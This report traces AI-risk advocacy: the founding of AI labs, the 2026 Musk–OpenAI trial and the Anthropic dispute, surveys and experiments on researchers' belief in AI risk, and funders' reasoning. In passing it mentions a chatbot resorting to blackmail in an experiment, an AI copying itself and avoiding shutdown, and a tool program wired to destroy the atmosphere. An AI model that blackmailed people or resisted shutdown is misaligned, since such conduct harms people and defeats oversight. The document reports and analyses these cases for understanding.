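Altman had already published warnings about superhuman AI when he emailed Musk in May 2015 to propose building it before Google did. In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he said he thought a new lab could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers by paying them as a start-up would, while a nonprofit held the technology for the world.

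In June Altman sent Musk a five-part plan, which became an exhibit in their 2026 trial. The Verge (2026) reports that the lab's mission was to "create the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment". A future in which many people held this power seemed safest to Altman. He also wanted safety to be a first-class requirement.

OpenAI's founders still had the danger in mind when they decided to build AI. Their remedy was to get there before Google and spread the benefits widely. This makes sense if the main danger is that one company will use AI to dominate everyone else, but much less sense if nobody knows how to control the AI, because wider access would give it more chances to escape.

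Musk's emails suggest that he worried a lot about domination. He wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever recalled his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". DeepMind did not welcome a second safety-minded lab, and Altman heard that it was about to offer everyone at OpenAI far more money to leave.

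In court in 2026, Musk explained OpenAI's form by asking what the opposite of Google would be and answering "An open-source non-profit", Dawn reported. But an email he wrote in November 2015, which OpenAI has published, is a better guide to what he thought at the time. In it he wrote that the planned structure did not "seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better.

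The race with Google soon put pressure on the lab's other aims. In July 2017 Musk asked a meeting of US governors to regulate AI before it was too late. Gregory writes in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that less than a week earlier, Sutskever had sent Musk a plan that included the line "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage." Musk could have sincerely wanted both regulation and the advantage, since someone who expects a dangerous race may want it regulated and still want to win it.

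Later that year Musk tried to take control of OpenAI and join it to Tesla. He wrote in an email, quoted by Fortune (2024), that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google, though even its chance of becoming a "counterweight" was small. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. OpenAI needed money quickly, so it created a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Altman told the 2026 jury that this was the only way to pay for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

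### The founding of Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei, whom Altman had thanked for help with his 2015 blog posts, led OpenAI's work on large language models. He thought the Microsoft deal was making the lab too commercial. According to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman and left when that failed. In 2021 about 15 of them founded Anthropic to build AI under very tight controls.

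Jaan Tallinn, the technologist MIRI could most plausibly claim to have persuaded, led Anthropic's first funding round. Two years later Anthropic accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, which was started eight years before those investments as a counterweight to Google.

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. He founded xAI the same year. When he introduced the company in July, he argued that the safest AI would be curious about the universe, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Yudkowsky would reply that such an AI might find plenty of things more interesting than living people, and that it could confine humans even if they did interest it.

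Musk sued OpenAI for ceasing to be a charity. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked him why his own company, xAI, was not one. "For profit companies can be socially beneficial," he answered. He also had to explain why xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own if he thought they were dangerous. He said that using them this way was standard practice.

The judge called it ironic that Musk was building such a company. Her remark could apply to all four companies, but the irony does not show that any of their founders was insincere.

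### The case for building first

Mustafa Suleyman, Hassabis's co-founder, rejected the charge of inconsistency, telling Metz and colleagues, "I don't see this as a contradictory position." He said that AI would bring huge benefits and that the goal was to reduce its harms without stopping it.

The reasoning can be sound. Suppose a careless company would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built superintelligence first, and a careful newcomer would have a 10% chance. If the newcomer has one chance in three of winning, the overall risk is:

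⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 20% ≈ 17%

That is lower than the 20% risk if the newcomer stayed out. But competition may make both companies hurry. If hurrying adds five percentage points to the risk from each, the total rises to about 22%, and the careful newcomer has made things worse. On these invented figures, he should stay out if he expects the race to add more than about three points.

There is some evidence that companies hurry to match their rivals. Google, for example, rushed out a chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Founders are also poor judges of the other figures, because each is estimating how careful he is and how careless his rivals are, and they cannot all be the most careful.

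Yudkowsky and Soares think both the 10% and the 20% should be close to 100%, and that it therefore hardly matters who wins. They complain that many founders worried about the wrong people "having" superintelligence and did not discuss the possibility that nobody would control it.

Hassabis, who rejects those figures, also doubted that a halt would work, and he did not sign the 2023 pause letter. He argued that chips and data centres would keep improving during a moratorium, so that when it ended, a clever programmer at home might be able to do what had once taken a large company. He preferred a race among a few leaders who all knew each other. His argument about hardware is a good objection to a short pause on training, but a weaker one to MIRI's proposal, which would also restrict hardware. Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter too, because he wanted governments to ban frontier development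 outright and to be willing to bomb data centres that defied the ban, according to a passage that williamkiely posted on LessWrong.

That May, Hassabis, Altman, Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Unlike the open letter of 2015, the statement explicitly mentioned extinction, so signing it was real evidence that they agreed the risk existed, though they disagreed about what to do next.

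The case for building first also depends on the public trusting the builder. At an event in London in April 2026, someone asked the journalist Sebastian Mallaby whether the world could trust Hassabis. Fortune (2026) reported that Mallaby, who had spoken to Hassabis for more than 30 hours and to about 100 people around him, was very confident that Hassabis had good values. Mallaby may well be right, but good values may not be enough, since Hassabis presumably also had them when he asked Google for an independent board.

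### The 2026 dispute over Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while competitors went ahead, according to Fortune (2026). Under its new policy, the company promised transparency and safety efforts to match those of its rivals.

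Kaplan was responding to people who want Anthropic to stop alone, whereas MIRI wants governments to stop everyone. Anthropic moved a little in that direction in June, when it warned in a post that AI might soon build better AI (recursive self-improvement). It wanted labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if that happened, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Some newspapers took this as a call for a pause. ControlAI, a campaign group that wanted a pause, pointed out in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that the company had only said it would be good for the world to have the option.

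On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They alleged that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and that it has weakened its safety pledges while lobbying for rules that suit it. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), within a week the statement had more than 1,000 signatures and the share sale had raised more than $81 billion.

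Soares signed for MIRI, as did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. But so did the psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing critic of AI doom, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) observed in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI. People could sign because they feared extinction, disliked hypocrisy or resented Anthropic's lobbying. By signing, Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, was also criticising a competitor. The signatures are good evidence that Anthropic had lost the trust of many people, but it is hard to tell from them what those people thought about superintelligence.

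Anthropic had already answered much the same charges that autumn, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson also cited the company's policy on when to slow down, which Anthropic had loosened in February.

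Amodei gave a more specific defence in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. He defended what he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company does well and its rivals have to copy its standards. Delaying a valuable product costs money, so it is better evidence than a mission statement. But Anthropic chose these examples itself, and a four-month delay is much less than the halt that MIRI wants.

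The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, took neither side entirely. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credited the company with bold and costly decisions and a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considered that culture inadequate. He thought Anthropic looks great if its methods can solve the problem, and that things look grim for everyone if they can't. People who agree about everything Anthropic has done can therefore still disagree about whether it should exist, because they may disagree about whether its methods will work.

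### What the institute wanted at the time

In 2010 the Singularity Institute was not asking for a halt to AI development, so it would be unfair to say that DeepMind's founders rejected one. The institute had once set out to build a superintelligence itself, and as late as 2012 it was saving money for a future team of Friendly AI researchers.

MIRI (2025) says that from 2000 to about 2022 it focused mainly on technical research to make it possible to build superintelligence without catastrophe. This oversimplifies the early years, when MIRI worked mostly on building a movement, but MIRI is right that for most of its history it hoped somebody would eventually build a safe superintelligence.

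In 2010, DeepMind's founders shared the institute's long-term aim. But Yudkowsky wanted to solve the safety problem first, while Hassabis and Legg expected to work on safety as they built the machine. Advocates had spent years describing superintelligence as something a sufficiently careful group might build, so they should not have been surprised when ambitious people saw themselves as that group.

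The scores below use the advocates' remedy at two dates, because the answer changes.

| Company | Is the risk real? | Agreement on the remedy | Conduct that lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Yes. The founders gave up money for safeguards | Partial in 2010, on building a safe AI eventually; no to a halt in 2023 | Mixed. It won conditions from Google but could not make them last |
| OpenAI | Yes, though Musk also feared a Google monopoly | No. Altman thought stopping AI was impossible | Doubtful. It made safety a founding aim but intensified the race |
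| Anthropic | Yes, and it still says so | Partial in 2026. It wants the option of a joint slowdown but not a halt now | Mixed. It delayed Mythos but dropped its promise to pause alone |
| xAI | Yes, in Musk's speeches | Partial in 2023. Musk signed the pause letter and built anyway | Little sign of any. It added another competitor |

The last column is the least certain. These companies may have lowered the risk by hiring people who cared about it, if Google or somebody else would have built equally powerful AI just as soon. But if the companies brought that AI forward by several years, their safety work would have to be very good to make up for the lost time.

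### MIRI's regrets

Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples of effects they view with ambivalence or regret. They write that MIRI introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference it organised. They also cite Altman's claim that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and add that, if this is true, it happened despite Yudkowsky's objection that OpenAI was a terrible idea.

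People seldom invent embarrassing facts about themselves, and other accounts support the introduction to Thiel well. The size of the introduction's effect is less certain, because an organisation can exaggerate its own importance even in a confession.

The two also write that MIRI's warnings became known as the ones a person had to dismiss to work on building truly intelligent machines. That fits Larry Page but doesn't fit Altman very well, since he repeated the warnings himself and still wanted to build them.

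When MIRI's leaders list what they wish had gone differently, the first effect they mention is the introduction to Thiel, though an evaluator who counted only changed minds would leave it out.

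## Surveys and experiments on belief in AI risk

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In each survey, at least half of respondents put the chance that advanced AI would turn out about as badly as human extinction at 5% or more. This suggests that many researchers took seriously the fears voiced by a few rich, unusual founders. But the surveys are only weak evidence that advocacy changed researchers' views, because nobody had asked the same question in 1999 to provide a baseline.

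### What researchers thought earlier

The closest thing to an early baseline is a 1973 poll, published by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that one question concerned the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

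Many specialists took some version of the danger seriously 27 years before the Singularity Institute was founded. It is unknown how many of them would have given it a 5% chance, because they answered in words, and one person may call a 5% risk negligible while another calls it substantial. Their successors may also have thought differently by 2000.

In 2006 the organisers of a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said it would never happen. Most voters therefore rejected the first step of the AI-risk argument, that machines will match human intelligence, or expected it only in the distant future. The published results do not include views on whether such machines would be dangerous.

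Bostrom and the philosopher Müller ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, partly to supply figures for *Superintelligence*. They asked people to suppose that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) responded. On average, they gave existential catastrophe an 18% chance, but answers differed widely among the four groups surveyed.

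| Group | Answers | Response rate | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |

More than two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Sceptics may also have declined to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered, but only three then did.

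The highly cited authors are the most useful group because they come closest to the leading researchers of the day and received the survey in May 2013, before Musk and Hawking began to warn the public. Their average of 8% suggests that some established researchers already thought a catastrophe was a real possibility. But the group had only 29 people, so one or two who were very worried could have raised the average a lot.

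### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues chose their sample more carefully. In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied (21%). Grace later recalled in AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that the invitation offered money and probably mentioned only "progress in the field". People learned of her interest in human extinction only after they had started the survey.

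The team asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, much as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The median answer for the worst outcome, "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, so at least half of the respondents gave it 5% or more.

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave their own field a one in twenty chance of ending in disaster, which is unusual for engineers. Many colleagues shared the worry of a researcher who admitted to it that year, whether or not he knew it. The result also makes it hard to argue that only outsiders who misunderstood AI could be concerned.

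But respondents did not have to accept the AI-risk argument to answer 5%. Extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome, and Grace, in *FAQ*, accepts that many respondents may have had something else in mind. For instance, a dictator could use obedient machines to enslave everyone without anyone losing control of an AI. Respondents were also answering about a world in which such machines exist, with no date given, so someone who thought building them would take 300 years could answer 5% and see no reason to do anything.

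A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. In the 2022 survey, which also had a median of 5%, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and 48% put it at 10% or more. Most respondents gave a number other than 5%, so "AI researchers think the risk is 5%" is an inaccurate summary.

How a survey asks for a small probability can greatly change the answer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique, describes an experiment by the institute, which studies how people make predictions. When the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

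Grace doubts that this undermines her surveys. She argues that anyone who meant one in a million would probably have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also knows of only one study that found such a large effect, and its subjects were college graduates in general, whereas AI researchers are more used to numbers. But AI Impacts conceded in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that the 5% "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities".

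### Changes between 2016 and 2023

Grace's team repeated the survey with nearly identical questions, so the results can be checked for a trend. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 researchers replied, or 17% of those contacted. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. According to AI Impacts, 2,778 people replied, or 15% of the 18,459 working email addresses.

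The team also showed some respondents Stuart Russell's short version of the second and third steps of the AI-risk argument, which cover faulty goals and reasons to gather resources. These respondents' answers come closer to testing the reasoning than the 5% figure does.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average chance of an extremely bad outcome | Not reported | 14% | 9% |
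| Thought Russell's problem very important, or among the field's most important | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |

The median did not change in seven years, even though AI improved enormously, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and hundreds of prominent people signed a statement about extinction. The 2023 average of 9% is also close to the 8% that Müller and Bostrom got from highly cited authors ten years earlier, although the questions differed slightly. There is little sign in these surveys that advocates made researchers think catastrophe more likely, if that was their aim.

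Researchers became much more sympathetic to safety research. Nearly all of the increase had happened by August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot explain it. Advocacy is a plausible cause, because the 2015 open letter and the grants that followed promoted this kind of work. But the field was growing very fast, and many of the 2022 respondents would have been students in 2016. The increase may therefore have come from newcomers with different opinions rather than from researchers changing their minds.

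Supporting safety research was also as easy as signing the open letter had been. Grace's definition included work on making AI systems easier to understand and on checking their behaviour mathematically. In 2023, researchers still did not generally think working on Russell's problem was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

The 2023 survey also had three questions that mentioned extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5% for such an outcome from AI advances in general and 10% for one caused specifically by people failing to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but both groups were large (1,321 and 661), so the gap shows how rough these estimates are.

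### Whether worried people were likelier to answer

Four out of five researchers invited to take the 2016 survey did not respond, and the later surveys had even lower response rates. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results exaggerate concern. The people who ran the surveys also had links to the advocates. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy all supported the 2016 survey.

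Grace's team compared respondents to the 2016 survey with a sample of nonrespondents. The two groups were similar in most respects, but the nonrespondents were somewhat more senior and averaged about 65% more citations. The surveys may therefore slightly overrepresent the views of younger researchers.

Grace has a good answer to the charge of bias. In 2023 she asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. The median answer among those who had thought about it "very little" or "a little" was 5%, the same as among everyone else. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have filled in the survey to promote it.

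Her answer makes it harder to credit the advocates with the 5%, because it means that researchers who had never paid much attention to the arguments were about as worried as the rest. Perhaps the conclusion had reached them through films, headlines and colleagues, in which case the advocates may deserve some credit. Or perhaps cautious people answer 5% when asked about a strange danger they have not studied.

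In 2023, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future AI risks were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. Some of these respondents must also have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

### Surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results for May and June 2026. The institute asked panelists for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

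The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. The figure was 10% if progress is fast and AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the fast case, the median expert also thought AI accounted for about two-thirds of all the catastrophic risk humanity faces this century.

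How worried an expert sounds depends a lot on how fast they think AI is improving. Two people could agree about whether machines will have dangerous goals, and one's answer could still be five times the other's. This is one reason to expect concern to rise as AI becomes more capable, even without further advocacy.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. These figures are less alarming than they look because the study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. A single hurricane can cost that much, so someone could accept all the estimates and still think human extinction impossible.

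### Knowing the argument as well as the conclusion

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 70% of respondents thought Russell's argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. AI Impacts also asked what people most misunderstood about AI. Of the 74 researchers who answered, 11 named the idea that AI will control people or come into conflict with them, and five named the idea that it will go outside its programming. The AI-risk argument does not depend on a machine breaking its programming, so these five may have been rejecting a version of it that Yudkowsky and Bostrom would also reject.

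The third step of the argument, that most goals give a system reasons to gather power, seems to have persuaded researchers least. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Researchers rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. By contrast, 82% thought it likely or very likely that AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

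Interviews are better than surveys for finding out why people reject an argument. Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and explained the main arguments for AI risk to them. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. They were split on whether the arguments were valid. Some thought engineers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or would test systems and catch any faults before releasing them. Others said nobody would give a machine a goal that would make it resist being switched off.

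Gates asked the same researchers five or six months later whether the conversation had affected them. About half (51%) said it had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a large effect for one conversation, if the researchers were right about it. But they may have been polite to someone who had taken an interest in their opinions, and there was no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else. A lasting effect on their beliefs also doesn't necessarily mean they became more concerned about AI risk.

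The interviews also suggest that advocacy had failed to reach many AI researchers by 2022. Most of those Gates interviewed did not recognise the word "alignment", although the Singularity Institute had been explaining these ideas for more than twenty years and Bostrom's best-seller was eight years old.

Many AI experts remained unfamiliar with the reasoning behind AI risk after ChatGPT made the subject famous. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, which found that many highly skilled people had "limited exposure to core AI safety concepts". Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's name for the third step of the argument. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the concepts.

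Field's result could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or equally that worried people seek out the arguments. To find out which is right, an evaluator would need to teach the concepts to some experts and not others, then compare their views.

Even people who work on AI safety do not all accept the same argument. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews from 2023 and early 2024 with 17 experts, all of whom already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted to some degree the story that a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Several thought their own movement had relied too much on theory, kept too much to itself, or put people off with extreme views. Many criticised MIRI, whose staff were not available to reply. These are the impressions of people who stayed in the field, though, and nobody has counted the researchers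 who were put off.

### Debates between sceptics and worried experts

If sceptics doubt AI risk only because they have not heard good arguments, hearing them should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It gave 80 specialists in various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters incentives to share their best arguments. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and could then revise them.

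At the end of the tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, concluded that four months of discussion had not changed either group's views much. They suspected that participants had looked for evidence to support what they already thought, which is easy to do when nobody can check the forecast for decades.

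The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller, more intensive exercise. It chose 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them to work out together why. The worried participants and the sceptics did not move far towards each other. The worried group, all specialists, finished with a median estimate of a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, finished at 0.12%.

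The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to narrow their twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. They disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

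These sceptics had spent weeks considering the best arguments their opponents could find, so they did not disagree out of ignorance. The two sides seem to have differed mainly about how soon such machines would matter and how well people would cope. Larry Page heard the argument from a close friend and was just as unconvinced, though for a different reason. Advocates who expect everyone who understands them to agree are probably mistaken.

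### Experiments with the public

In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They report the answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

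About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Of these, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 did not change. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was only one step up among the survey's seven wide answer ranges. The average rose by about six percentage points.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
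|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event changed newcomers' views most and experts' views hardly at all. This fits the tournaments, where people with settled views kept them. It also fits the account of Musk's lunch with Hassabis in which the danger was new to Musk. The first advocate to explain the argument to someone may have much more influence than the tenth, but two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to prove that expertise makes people resistant.

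The experiment had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. Forty people filled in the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because they were unimpressed. Those who stayed had just heard a persuasive speaker warn that everyone might die, and may have felt they ought to look worried. Nobody checked later whether they still felt that way. The audience was also unusually concerned before the talk, when 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

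In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that warned of AI catastrophe, described AI's present harms or described its benefits. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups could be attributed to the headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from problems AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They found that reading warnings of catastrophe increased people's worry about it without reducing their worry about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read.

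The complaint that warnings about superintelligence distract from other problems seems to be wrong about the public's worries. It could still be right about government money or attention, because a legislator who spends a week on superintelligence has one week less for anything else. The experiments measured people's views soon after they read a headline, so they cannot show whether reading such headlines for years has the same effect.

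### Measuring outreach through online creators

Advocates have recently begun paying popular video makers to explain AI risk. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

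Paying YouTube creators is clearly an effective way to expose people to the subject of AI risk, and it reaches much larger audiences than the Singularity Summits could. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another channel to make had 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science series *SciShow* had 1.8 million.

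Views measure exposure, the second step between an advocate's work and its effects, but not very well, since someone who clicks and leaves has learned almost nothing. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. The video did poorly at first, but after he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, it went on to get 10 million views. The new title made more people click without making the argument more convincing.

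Minutes watched are a better measure, because they leave out most people who click by mistake. But viewers can watch to the end because they enjoy being frightened or want to write an angry comment. If a million people watch for ten minutes each, the total is ten million minutes whether 50,000 of them change their minds or nobody does. Many viewers may also have agreed already, since people tend to choose channels they like.

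A video's creator could measure its effect on belief by inviting a large group to take part in a study, showing the video to a random half, and asking everyone the same questions a month later. Without such a study, it would be hard to tell whether a rise in public concern after a campaign came from the campaign or from news about AI.

So much exposure may not have changed people's priorities. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing experts who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. This is compatible with the poll in which 70% of voters called the risk a global priority, because people can agree with a worrying statement and still worry more about their jobs.

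The people advocates pay to spread their message may not believe it. Hank Green, whose YouTube science channel ran the sponsored *SciShow* episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he took both sides seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

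## How funders weighed advocacy against research

Holden Karnofsky and his colleagues had to judge several times how much the research and the advocacy of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) were each worth, and they published much of their reasoning. They did this first at GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded, and then at Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving), which GiveWell ran with the foundation Good Ventures. They declined to recommend the institute in 2012, gave it $500,000 in 2016 and committed $3.75 million in 2017, although they remained sceptical of its research.

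### The 2011 conversation

When Karnofsky phoned Jaan Tallinn in May 2011, he first asked whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to make AI safer. Tallinn replied that its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem, because the AI developers he talked to were often unaware of it. In the transcript, which both men edited, Tallinn cites Moshe Looks, whom he describes as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right.

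Karnofsky asked whether the institute should raise awareness or develop tools. "Clearly tools are more valuable than awareness," Tallinn said. He meant tools such as tripwires, hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly.

Tallinn's two answers are consistent, but they were awkward for donors because the institute had proved itself at advocacy and Tallinn wanted donors to pay for research it had not yet done. Karnofsky asked whether this particular team could build such tools. Tallinn vouched for the team's intelligence and wanted it to try, though he thought it had enough money for its work at the time.

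Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone had built a computer. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He said he therefore felt like a patient with a terminal disease, who can't wait for the ideal time to look for a cure. He also compared the work to defusing a bomb.

Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted that there was a bomb to defuse. He found the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they would most likely not apply to whatever happened. He thought that if there was a bomb, it might look very different from what the institute expected, and trying to defuse it might set it off.

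Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had heard the institute's argument by 2011, on a call with a committed supporter, but he rejected the way the institute framed it. Something else must have happened between the call and his later warnings about AI, such as progress in the technology. His warnings are therefore weak evidence that the institute converted him.

### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute, the earliest of the public exchanges with the funder that MIRI (2016) later listed. He had three main objections to its argument:

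1. A "Friendly" AI would itself be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90%. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, he argued, and this one would bet the world on an untested theory.
2. The institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent program could work the same way, calculating which action would best serve a goal and then displaying the answer for people to consider.
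3. The institute's work would matter only if AI developed in a rather specific way. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky had already raised the tool idea with Tallinn by email after their call. Tallinn replied that somebody could connect the tool to a trivial "master" program. The program might repeatedly query the tool for data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, and then send it. Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to take over the world.

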